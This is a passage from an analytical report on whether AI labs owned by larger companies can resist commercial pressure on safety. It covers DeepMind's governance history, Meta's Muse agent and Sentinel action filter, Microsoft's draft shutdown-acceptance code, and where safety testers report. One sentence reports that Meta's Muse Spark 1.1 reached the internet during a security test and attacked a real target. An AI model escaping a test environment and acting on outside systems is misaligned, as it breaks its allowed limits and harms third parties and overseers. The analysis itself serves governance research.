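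If the engineer is right, the effect on safety could be good or bad. Coding skill is close to skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, so a lab that concentrates on search answers may reach some dangerous abilities later. But once the parent notices it has fallen behind, it may demand that the lab catch up quickly. The same engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the team was in a race.

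Another anonymous researcher at the lab told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the Pentagon agreement, because Google had never clearly told them. Turner, writing under his own name, also says Google never announced the agreement internally. Staff who don't know how the group will use their model can't assess the risks of that use.

### Can a rich parent afford to wait?

A lab inside a larger company can arguably be more patient because its parent has other sources of revenue. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on models is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic. He said Google could do very well in AI overall without having the best model, since it also owns the applications, the cloud service and the chips.

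Events in 2026 partly bore him out. In May, Google announced that it would release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and was still testing the model in August. Google's other businesses could carry the cost of the delay. However, three engineers blamed the delay on the company's neglect of coding, not on safety concerns. Pichai replaced the head of the lab in August, and Nolan suggested that headquarters might have run out of patience. Nothing in this episode suggests that Google would choose to delay a model for safety.

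Meta's Muse is a better example, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave safety as the reason for delaying it. Muse is an agent that uses a web browser on a computer in Meta's cloud and can act in a user's other online accounts. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026. A week later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had held it back for several months to make it safe and secure. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added, in a post quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

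Some independent evidence supports his account. Before the launch, The Information's *Inside Meta's Efforts* described an extensive effort to make the agent safe. The finished product also contains safeguards that would have taken time to build. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system, Sentinel, that stands between the agent and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A user can grant access for a single task or a limited time, and can give the agent read-only access to a service. Meta avoided asking for approval at every small step, because people who see too many requests start agreeing without reading them.

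But Meta also had ordinary business reasons to wait. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on delays to Meta's agents as a commercial problem, since Zuckerberg was counting on agents to earn back the company's spending on data centres. An agent that deletes a customer's files or buys the wrong thing is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, and its maker will want to fix it whoever owns the company. Most of the harms that Sentinel prevents would fall on Muse's users, who can cancel. A model that helps a stranger build a weapon harms people who were never customers, so the Muse delay is weak evidence of how long Meta would wait to prevent that.

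The delay also covered only the agent, not the Muse Spark models. In August Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a security test and attacked a real target, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).

### Are liability and competition enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that companies and countries slow AI development together, and Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. Drawing a general lesson from the delay, Zuckerberg replied that every lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace because it faces significant liability if its models cause harm. CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) reports that he also cited competition as an incentive.

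In terms of the previous section's worked example, Zuckerberg was saying that companies already bear enough of the harm they cause to make safety testing financially worthwhile. The head office in that example needed to bear about 16% of the harm. Whether a real company bears that much depends on what victims can prove and what courts award. Competition discourages faults that buyers notice, such as a leaked message, but it also rewards the company that launches first. Meta is also spending politically against state regulation of AI. Platformer cites a plan for $65 million in 2026 and four political action committees, which raise money to influence elections. Where state rules would make developers responsible for harm, that spending works against the incentive Zuckerberg described.

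In an interview recorded shortly before the Muse launch, Zuckerberg called it "quite dangerous" for labs to train more advanced models and then not release them, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He gives his reasoning in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He thinks the greater danger is a few institutions controlling superintelligence, so he wants to spread it widely, with free versions for billions of people. Someone at any company could sincerely hold this view, but it also suits Meta, which makes its money from free services with billions of users.

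The interviewer's follow-up question named Anthropic and OpenAI as labs that hold models back. If they do, companies without a parent can also afford to wait, at least while investors expect large returns later. But the call for a joint slowdown suggests that waiting alone is hard, since a lab that could easily do so would have less need of an agreement. Meta's wealth may also make such an agreement harder to reach. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that coordination fails if one party stays out, and Meta is now close enough to the frontier for its absence to matter.

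In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. These rules are a commercial sacrifice if they mean that the product completes less work. They may also be good business, because Microsoft's corporate customers want software they can stop. xAI, by contrast, has offered permissive modes of Grok to people who want fewer limits. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. For now the draft is evidence of what the company says it wants, which its models' behaviour can't yet confirm or refute.

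### Evidence that would tell the claims apart

Both claims may be true of the same company, since a parent can tolerate a delay in one product while demanding speed in another. But they lead to different predictions, and the table lists four that outsiders could check if they had better records.

| What to compare | If the parent mainly pushes for release | If the parent mainly makes waiting affordable |
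|---|---|---|
| Delays for severe risks at labs with and without parents | Labs with parents delay less often | Labs with parents delay more often, and for longer |
| Launch dates tied to the parent's events or product plans | The date holds even if safety tests are unfinished | The date moves |
| The same lab before and after a larger company buys it | Less time between the first test results and release | More time |
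| Contracts the group turns down on safety or ethical grounds | Only small ones, or ones that don't affect its other businesses | Some large ones, at a cost to other businesses |

Developers publish release dates and usually model cards, but they rarely disclose when each test ended, when the product team wanted to launch, or why a launch slipped. Outsiders therefore see the delays that a chief executive chooses to explain, and he has good reason to attribute them to caution. The third comparison avoids some differences between companies, though a lab's models and rivals also change after a purchase. A launch-review record would be more direct evidence, especially if it showed that a model was ready to sell, a test result pointed to severe harm to outsiders, and the parent accepted the lost revenue. Neither Muse nor Gemini 3.5 Pro is known to be such a case.

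## Can a lab keep its own decision rights inside a parent company?

A lab could resist commercial pressure from its parent if it had the right to make some decisions itself, such as whether to release a model or which customers may use it. DeepMind made the longest known attempt to secure such rights. Its founders negotiated for them before selling the company to Google and for years afterwards, but in 2026 the lab lost even its separate chief executive.

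### The ethics board

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind in January 2014. Demis Hassabis did not need to sell, according to *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843. DeepMind had plenty of cash, and Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. This gave him unusual bargaining power, which he spent much of 2013 using. DeepMind would get Google's money and computing power but operate as a separate entity and stay in London.

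Google also promised an ethics board, and Hodson reported that a contract backed the promise. A person familiar with the sale told him that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers drafted. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. According to another source, all three founders (Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg) had seats. The companies did not name the other members, so outsiders could not tell whether the founders had a majority. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

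The trigger was a weak point in this design because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and a lab whose models become more general gradually may never reach a day when everyone accepts that the board should take over. Until then, the AGI clause did not cover the products Google built with DeepMind's research.

Elon Musk, a member of the board, hosted its meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. The meeting failed, and by the end of the year Musk had helped found OpenAI, a direct rival. Such a board is hard to fill because outsiders who know enough about AI to judge a lab's decisions often have AI interests of their own.

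### The bid for independence, 2015 to 2021

In the same month, Google announced it would reorganise under a new holding company, Alphabet. DeepMind's founders saw a chance to get a semi-independent structure. Their effort became known as Project Mario, and the talks went on for years.

The founders' aims became public in May 2021, when Parmy Olson reported the end of the talks in The Wall Street Journal's *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy*. Among other ideas, they had asked for a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, according to passages of the report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. A nonprofit normally has no shareholders, and its trustees or members choose its leaders. Google, which held all the votes, would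 have kept only those that the new rules gave it.

Alphabet would still have had to fund a more independent DeepMind, because DeepMind could not support itself. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, spent £200 million on staff and lost £282 million. Hodson wrote that AI researchers wondered privately whether Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, would cut DeepMind back as Alphabet had cut Google Fiber, its internet-service business. By 2019 the yearly loss had reached £477 million, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. Google told the founders that a nonprofit structure made no sense given how much money it had already invested.

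During the talks, Google absorbed one part of DeepMind outright. Suleyman had set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build Streams, an app that warned doctors when a patient was getting worse. The app needed hospital records, and Suleyman wrote that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and the plan to fold DeepMind Health into it became public five days later. Hodson learned from freedom of information requests that the partner hospitals had three days' notice.

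Suleyman had also created an independent review panel for the health work. One member, Mike Bracken, quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was mostly for show, according to several people familiar with the event. They said Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director, an outside member of a company's board. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel could not stop the transfer. Its chair, Julian Huppert, defended the panel by saying that members had no duty of confidentiality and could criticise DeepMind in public.

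The hospitals had a stronger position than the panel because they were outside the corporate group and had signed their own contracts, so Google could not simply reorganise them. DeepMind told Hodson that none of its contracts had yet moved to Google, that none would without the hospital's consent, and that the change would not let Google use patient data in its other products.

Hassabis told staff on a video call in April 2021 that DeepMind's attempt to win a more autonomous structure was over, and that an ethics board staffed mostly by senior Google executives would review its research and how it was used. Olson later identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind described the outcome more favorably to The Verge, saying that it had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

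Google had reasonable grounds besides money for refusing. The founders wanted to keep AGI out of the hands of one company, but a board on which they held three seats and whose other members were secret would have been a poor substitute for public control. A council of Google executives can also see how products across the group use a model, and may be able to stop one. However, the council members' careers depend on the company whose plans they review.

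### The merger with Google Brain

DeepMind operated as a separate company within Alphabet until April 2023, according to the introduction to The Verge's *Decoder* podcast interview with Hassabis. Google then merged it with its Brain research team. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis told staff in a memo that the lab needed to work faster and "simplify the way we make decisions".

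Under the memo, Kavukcuoglu was to lead the new Scientific Board, with members from across the merged organisations. Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu, Legg, Jeff Dean and Zoubin Ghahramani, who all worked for Google, were to choose its members. The board could bring scientific judgement to the lab's research plans, but no outsider had a vote.

The merger made Hassabis's lab less separate from the group but also gave him more influence within it, because he now ran Google's main AI research effort and had Brain's researchers under him. Someone who wants to influence how a large company uses AI might sensibly accept that exchange. But he had that influence as a senior manager, and Google could take it away by giving him another job.

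The Decoder, a German AI news site unconnected with the podcast, reported that he had considered leaving before the merger. It also reported lasting tensions between the two teams and said he had made changes to restore the importance of pure research.

### August 2026

Hassabis gave up the chief executive title on 5 August 2026 and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai. Google did not appoint a new chief executive for the lab. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, noted two competing readings of the change.

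Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that staff also noticed the lower title.

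A Google spokesperson disputed this account, telling Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Google described Hassabis's new position as an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. In his own letter to staff, Hassabis said he had decided to hand over daily operations to concentrate on the larger questions about AGI.

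Kavukcuoglu's background partly supports Google's reading. He had been at DeepMind for 13 years and had started its deep learning team, so Google did not put an advertising or cloud executive in charge. Axios, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that he had also been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. Hassabis wrote that the Gemini models had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while". The announcement may therefore have changed less about who ran the models than the titles suggest.

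Both readings could be accurate, because they concern different decisions. A lab can be free to choose its research topics while the parent decides when models launch and who may buy them. Google has not said which decisions "research autonomy" covers. For severe risks, the important decision is whether to release a model when Pichai wants to and the head of the lab does not. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, so Pichai would ordinarily decide. Hassabis can object, but he and Pichai both describe his role towards the lab as advisory. Unlike the chair of a company's board, who has a vote on it, the chair of a business unit has only the powers the company attaches to the title.

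Hassabis wrote in the same letter that he felt AGI was "close at hand". The 2014 Ethics and Safety Review Agreement was written for that stage, yet neither man's letter mentioned an Ethics Board.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced his departure on the same day, though Google said the two moves were unconnected. He and three colleagues were founding Discovery Loop to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company allowed decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

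Dean had spent 27 years at Google, so his view of what a listed company permits deserves some weight. But he was promoting a new business and was not talking about safety in particular. Discovery Loop won't be entirely free of Google either, because Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply its cloud computing.

### Why the promises were hard to enforce

DeepMind was a British company with one shareholder. Under Britain's Companies Act, shareholders with more than half the votes can remove a director, whatever the company has agreed with that director. Those with three-quarters can rewrite the articles of association, the company's internal constitution. A company may entrench a clause to make it harder to change, but shareholders can still change it if they all agree, so a parent that is the only shareholder can change it alone.

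A different weakness of a contract between the parent and the lab is that somebody has to enforce it. If Google had broken its agreement with DeepMind, DeepMind would naturally have been the one to sue, but Google could replace its directors. The founders might have sued in their own names if the contract gave them rights, but they worked for Google and were still waiting for part of their money from the sale. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the founders' final payments by two years. He estimated that Hassabis's shares were worth about £100 million.

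The Pentagon agreement of 2026 illustrates how hard it is for a lab to keep its decision rights inside a parent company. Hassabis had reportedly sold DeepMind on the condition that Google would not put its technology to military use. Nobody is known to have gone to court over that condition when Google offered Gemini for classified work.

The parent also funds the lab. Even if the lab has a clear legal right to refuse a project, the parent can respond by cutting its budget, giving it fewer chips or freezing hiring, without necessarily breaking the contract. The head of the lab can foresee this and may agree to the project before the parent makes any threat.

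Start-up founders face a milder version of the same problem. According to Fortune (2025), some negotiate complete control of their boards, but if the company performs poorly, investors in the next funding round bring back more conventional terms. A lab inside a larger company faces something like a funding round every year when the parent sets its budget, and it has only one possible investor. DeepMind's standing was highest after AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016. By August 2026, Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, and Google had much more reason to step in than it had then.

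Reorganisation can also make a promise meaningless without anyone openly breaking it. A contract might protect DeepMind's technology, but the Gemini models come from a merged unit that includes former Brain staff and runs on Google's chips. Lawyers could argue for years over which parts of Gemini the old agreement covers. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually responded to serious underperformance with "a huge reorg" that reallocated computing power and reset priorities. Each reorganisation gives the parent another chance to drop an old commitment.

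For most of its history, DeepMind relied on informal sources of power. Hodson identified several, including the loyalty of researchers who cared more about Hassabis's mission than about Google's revenue. DeepMind also brought Google good publicity, and Larry Page, then chief executive of Alphabet, sympathised with its aims. All of these can fade. Page stepped down in December 2019, and by 2026 prominent researchers were leaving for rivals. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic.

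### What could bind a parent?

A commitment is more likely to last if someone outside the group can enforce it. The hospitals' contracts worked this way. A lab and its parent could sign a contract with a government testing institute, promising not to release a model above a certain level of danger without the institute's written opinion. The contract would have to specify the consequences of a breach, because courts often award money instead of ordering a company to keep its word, and a very rich parent might prefer to pay. A duty to publish the institute's objection before launch would be harder to escape by paying.

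A special share, often called a golden share, gives its holder a veto over specified decisions but little or no financial interest in the lab. If an outsider holds it, the parent is no longer the only shareholder and cannot change the lab's articles of association alone. The share can also carry enough votes to block the dismissal of a particular director.

Golden shares can work in a company with a parent. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a golden share that let it veto moves such as taking the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Three months later, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the government objected. But an AI lab is much easier to move than a steel plant. A parent could leave the protected company intact and hire its researchers into another unit, with new chips and a copy of the model.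 A golden share for a lab would therefore need to cover transfers of staff, computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Even then, researchers could resign and rejoin elsewhere in the group.

A government could hold the share, but it may want the model for its own purposes, as the Pentagon did. Another option is a trust, whose trustees hold the share for a stated purpose and cannot profit from a launch. Anthropic gave such a trust the power to elect a majority of its directors. A trust's independence depends on who appoints the trustees and who pays for their advice. If the parent controls either, it can gradually fill the trust with people who agree with it.

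An outside director with a veto would be simpler to arrange but easier to get around. Suppose the lab's board has three founders, three executives from the parent and three outsiders. The parent needs five of the nine votes, so it must persuade two outsiders. If it chooses the outsiders and can dismiss them, it can count on six votes when the matter is important enough. A director who holds out may lack legal support, because courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary should manage it in the parent's interests.

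A parent company can avoid a veto over dismissals by pressing someone to resign. When News Corp bought the publisher of The Wall Street Journal in 2007, it agreed that a committee of outsiders would have to approve the hiring and firing of the paper's top editors. The managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure about four months after the sale closed, so News Corp never had to ask the committee to approve a dismissal. The head of an AI lab could leave in the same way, with a generous payment and a new title.

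None of these instruments makes a lab careful. A lab with full autonomy could release a dangerous model over its parent's objections, and a golden share might protect that decision as firmly as a cautious one. It would be safer to let the lab refuse a launch but not launch alone, so that both the lab and the parent have to approve a release.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lab's reviewers wrongly approve one dangerous model in ten and the parent's reviewers one in five. If the parent can overrule the lab in either direction, one dangerous model in five is released. If both must approve and their mistakes are unrelated, the figure falls to one in fifty. The real gain would be smaller because both sets of reviewers would rely on many of the same test results. Requiring both approvals would also hold up more safe models.

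A parent would lose less by granting this narrower right than what DeepMind's founders asked for. It would keep the shares, the profits and the power to stop the lab, and would give up only the power to force a release. The best time to ask for it is before the sale, when the founders can still refuse.

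## Where in the company should the safety staff report?

A lab that can refuse a launch still needs people who will find out whether a model is dangerous, and managers who will listen to them. Whoever those people report to sets their pay and budget, and often influences which models they see and when. A manager who has to release the model on time may not welcome bad news, while one in a distant department may welcome it but get it too late, because the testers there see the model only when it is nearly finished. BP and Boeing faced a similar choice over safety staff, and Google has changed where its safety staff report several times since 2018.

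### Google's Responsible Innovation team

Jen Gennai, who had helped write Google's AI principles, founded the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to put them into practice. Its specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with engineers to check products for fairness, privacy and safety, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team was part of a compliance office, not a research lab. That office was in Google's global affairs division, which also handles lobbying and public policy, as Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024).

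Google's preparations for Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, put the team under pressure. In December 2022 senior leaders declared a competitive "code red" and became more willing to take risks. Employees cited in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database said the leaders decided that the public might forgive a new product's faults if Google called it an experiment. (Google used a similar label in 2025 to explain the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.) Google scored products for release readiness in several categories. Gennai told her team that engineers still had to reach 100% in some categories, such as child safety, but that Google might not have time to wait for perfection in others.

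In February 2023 a Google employee wrote in an internal message seen by almost 7,000 people, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Staff had warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving and on landing a plane could lead to serious injury or death. In March, Gennai overruled a risk assessment by her own team, and Google released Bard as a preview soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Gennai told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone and that she had passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose a limited launch.

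On either account, the team could object to a launch but not stop it. Working outside the lab did not protect the team, because a separate reporting line protects reviewers only from managers below the point where it meets the line of the people they review. The reviewers and the product managers had different bosses, but their reporting lines met at the top of the company, where leaders had already decided to hurry.

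Gennai left the role in January 2024, and Google split up her team of about 30. A spokesperson told Wired that 90% of them had moved to Trust and Safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and was then also part of global affairs. Trust and Safety came to represent the work in public, and its vice president, Laurie Richardson, signed Google's 2024 report on AI responsibility.

### Into DeepMind in 2024, out again in 2026

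A second group of responsibility staff worked in Google Research. In February 2021 Google put them under one executive, Marian Croak, to stabilise the teams after a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who had co-led its AI ethics research. In *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, Grant and Bass (2021) described the change as a way to centralise work that several teams had shared.

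In April 2024, Sundar Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's Research division would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He was moving Research's model builders to the lab at the same time, so the responsibility staff were partly following their colleagues. Other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing. Google was also standardising the requirements for launching AI features.

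This was a reasonable division of work. Staff in the lab could catch a flaw in a model while its developers could still retrain it, and staff in the centre could catch problems that appeared only when a product team put the model into Search or a phone. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility clearer at every level. He also presented the reorganisation as a way to simplify decisions and work faster, but simpler and faster decisions do not always help safety reviewers.

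In late August 2026, Google told staff that it would move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs in early September. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing the internal email. The other published accounts draw on her report. Some of the 90 may have been among those who joined the lab in 2024, but these accounts do not include individual staff histories.

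The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. The testing matters most for severe risks, because Google learns from it whether a model has reached the warning levels in the company's frontier safety framework.

Some members of the team feared that the move would make their research less independent and give them less access to the work of Gemini's developers. They said this could stop them from asking the right research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. For example, a tester who hears at lunch that a new model has become surprisingly good at planning laboratory experiments can write a test for that the same week, while a tester in another division might learn of it only from the finished model card.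 DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports a further worry that the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity threats in new models. Several people asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused. Blueprint for Free Speech does not name those research teams, so it is hard to tell how much safety testing DeepMind still does itself.

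Google denied that the change would harm its safety programmes. It said many teams across the company worked on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen "their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

This has some advantages. If Trust and Safety is still in global affairs, the move puts the two groups in the same division. It also means the testers no longer report up to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who is responsible for releasing Gemini as well as for research. And Kent Walker, the president of global affairs, is senior enough to take an objection directly to Pichai. But Google's reasoning fits poorly with Pichai's in 2024, when he thought responsibility staff would do better work close to the models.

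Global affairs also has its own conflict of interest. Part of its job is to persuade governments to regulate Google lightly and to buy from it, and Walker defended the Pentagon agreement to staff. If the team found that Gemini could help someone make a biological weapon, legislators who want stricter rules could use the result against the division's lobbyists. Nobody has reported that global affairs has changed, delayed or suppressed a result. But staff may avoid looking for damaging results, or write them up less plainly, when their pay depends on people whose job includes lobbying.

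### The three lines model and internal audit

Other industries have a standard way of dividing this work, called the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies it to AI labs. The first line is the people who make and sell the product, which in a lab means the researchers who train a model and the managers who launch it. They are ultimately responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists, such as security and compliance staff, who help the first line but also monitor and challenge it. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, and is independent of senior management. External auditors and regulators are outside all three lines.

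"Internal audit" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A Google team that tries to make Gemini explain how to culture a pathogen is testing a model, which is first- or second-line work. An internal auditor would ask whether that team had enough time, whether it received the version customers would get, and whether anyone acted on its findings.

Schuett argues that internal auditors could help a frontier developer by finding risk practices that do not work and giving whistleblowers someone to approach. He says they could also give directors a more accurate picture of the risks than executives do, since executives have reasons to sound reassuring. He cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, and work by Steinbart and colleagues showing that internal audits of computer systems can improve information security. The last finding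 is probably the most relevant, since labs have to protect model weights from theft. But much of this research shows only a correlation, and well-run companies may be more likely to pay for good auditors. None of the studies measured whether an audit made an AI model less dangerous.

Schuett also names three limits. Audits add friction, because staff have to stop testing or building to answer an auditor's questions. Senior managers can capture the auditors, for example by influencing their budget and careers despite the formal line to the board. And the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. This is a serious difficulty in AI, because an auditor can easily check that a test took place, but few people can judge whether the testers drew out everything a model could do, and experts disagree about how to do that. He accepts that internal audit might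 not be enough, but calls it an obvious first step.

Most listed companies already use the three lines model, according to Schuett, so a lab's parent company probably has auditors who can report to the board, while a start-up would have to create the whole function. But the parent's auditors will mostly know about accounts, data protection and computer security. The board would have to pay for people who understand model testing. It would also have to put frontier risks on the yearly audit plan, where they would compete with every other risk in the group for the auditors' time.

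### Four places to put the safety function

The table compares four placements for the safety staff. The entries are judgements about how such units usually work, and a company can make its own unit work differently in any of these respects by writing different rules.

| Placement | Access to models | Independence | Authority to block a launch | Exposure to other agendas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the lab | Early and detailed, including versions without safeguards | Weak if the head of the lab also answers for launch dates | Strong when the head of the lab agrees, otherwise slight | Beating rival labs, pleasing colleagues |
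| Central compliance | Depends on what the lab hands over | Fairly good, since compliance has no launch targets | Strong where every launch needs its signature | Meeting the letter of the rules at low cost |
| Policy or legal | Depends on what the lab hands over | Free of the lab's targets but tied to the group's public position | Strong on questions of law, otherwise advisory | Lobbying, lawsuits, government contracts |
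| Internal audit, reporting to the board | Broad access to records, usually after the event | Strongest | None over a single launch, unless the board acts | Competing risks elsewhere in the group |

Suppose testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a model gives a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen. Testers inside the lab can show the result to the model's developers that afternoon and repeat the test on an earlier version to see when the ability appeared. Whether the launch is delayed then depends mainly on the head of the lab. Testers in central compliance may need longer to get access to the model and understand the result, but they can withhold approval for the launch without the lab head's permission.

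When the same finding reaches a policy or legal department, someone will also ask what the company has told regulators about the model. A lawyer may want to limit who receives the written result, because a plaintiff could later use it as evidence that the company knew about the problem. That advice may be sound for the company, but the engineers who could fix the problem may then learn less about it. Lawyers can also be unusually effective at stopping things, and an executive who would argue with a biologist may give way at once to a general counsel.

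The auditor would probably not hear of the result before the launch. But an auditor who looked back over a year might notice that managers had overruled four of the testers' five objections, each for a reason that had seemed good at the time. People working on a single launch rarely see that kind of pattern.

A company can combine these options. Testers can have desks, computing accounts and daily conversations in the lab while a manager outside it sets their pay and promotions. Banks often seat risk officers near the traders they monitor but have them report to a chief risk officer. The drawbacks are that two bosses can give conflicting orders and that people who sit together all day become reluctant to embarrass each other. Still, the arrangement lets a company decide what testers can see separately from who can punish them for what they find. Most of the argument about Google's transfer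 comes from treating these as one decision.

The effect of moving the 90 people to global affairs depends a good deal on which rights they kept. They would lose little if they could still examine models during training, learn of launches in advance, vote in the launch review and take an objection to the board. Google (2025) describes "leadership reviews" before and after launch that cover safety, privacy and security requirements for models and applications. A seat in those reviews would matter more to the team than being part of DeepMind. If Google published the date on which the team first received each model, outsiders could see whether it had been getting access later since September.

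### What 12 developers have promised in writing

Frontier safety frameworks give some evidence of how developers assign these roles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion received a score from 0% (no mention) to 100%, with firm promises scoring higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

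Governance scores ranged from 7% at Cohere, a Canadian start-up, to 49% at Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Seven of the 12 developers scored zero for involving internal audit. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a post in detail, though three others, including Microsoft, mentioned something similar.

A developer that copied the best governance provision from each of its peers would score 75% on governance, 55 points above the median. No other part of the assessment has so wide a gap. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to copy because other industries have already worked out how to do it, whereas measuring AI risks still needs new science. If they are right, developers score low more because they are unwilling to adopt these provisions than because they don't know how.

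Their results also allow a rough comparison of developers with and without a parent company. The table uses each developer's ownership in 2025, before SpaceX bought xAI, so xAI counts as stand-alone. It leaves out G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that scored 38%, because it is hard to put in either row.

| Position in 2025 | Governance scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a larger company | Microsoft 25%, NVIDIA 23%, Amazon 21%, Naver 18%, Meta 15%, Google DeepMind 12% | 19% | 19.5% |
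| Stand-alone | Anthropic 49%, OpenAI 35%, xAI 16%, Magic 10%, Cohere 7% | 23.4% | 16% |

The stand-alone developers have the higher average but the lower median. Anthropic alone accounts for the higher average, because the other four average 17%. With only 11 companies, one rewritten document could reverse the result. Size also complicates the comparison, because Cohere and Magic are small and have fewer people to write and run a risk programme. Among the best-known labs, Anthropic and OpenAI clearly scored higher than Google DeepMind and Meta, but two companies on each side are too few to establish that having a parent company caused the difference.

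The method may also underrate labs with parent companies, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks themselves. A parent's audit department, compliance office and board committees might do much work that never appears in a document about AI, while a company without a parent, like Anthropic, has nowhere else to describe its governance. On the other hand, a company may not keep its written commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results.

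Other raters have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% overall, while Stelling and colleagues gave them 20% and 21%. They explain that other raters also counted safety research and model cards, and that Google's framework used more discretionary wording than Meta's. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which received the second-highest governance score.

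Companies can already face penalties for breaking these promises. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. Alphabet could easily afford such a fine. But the law helps compliance staff argue against skipping a promised test, because doing so is now a legal matter as well as a scientific one.

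Some of the scores are out of date because Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026 and Meta replaced its own in April. Meta's new version would probably score above 15% on governance, because in it Meta names the decision-makers, promises them resources and sets up a route for complaints.

### Who decides at Meta

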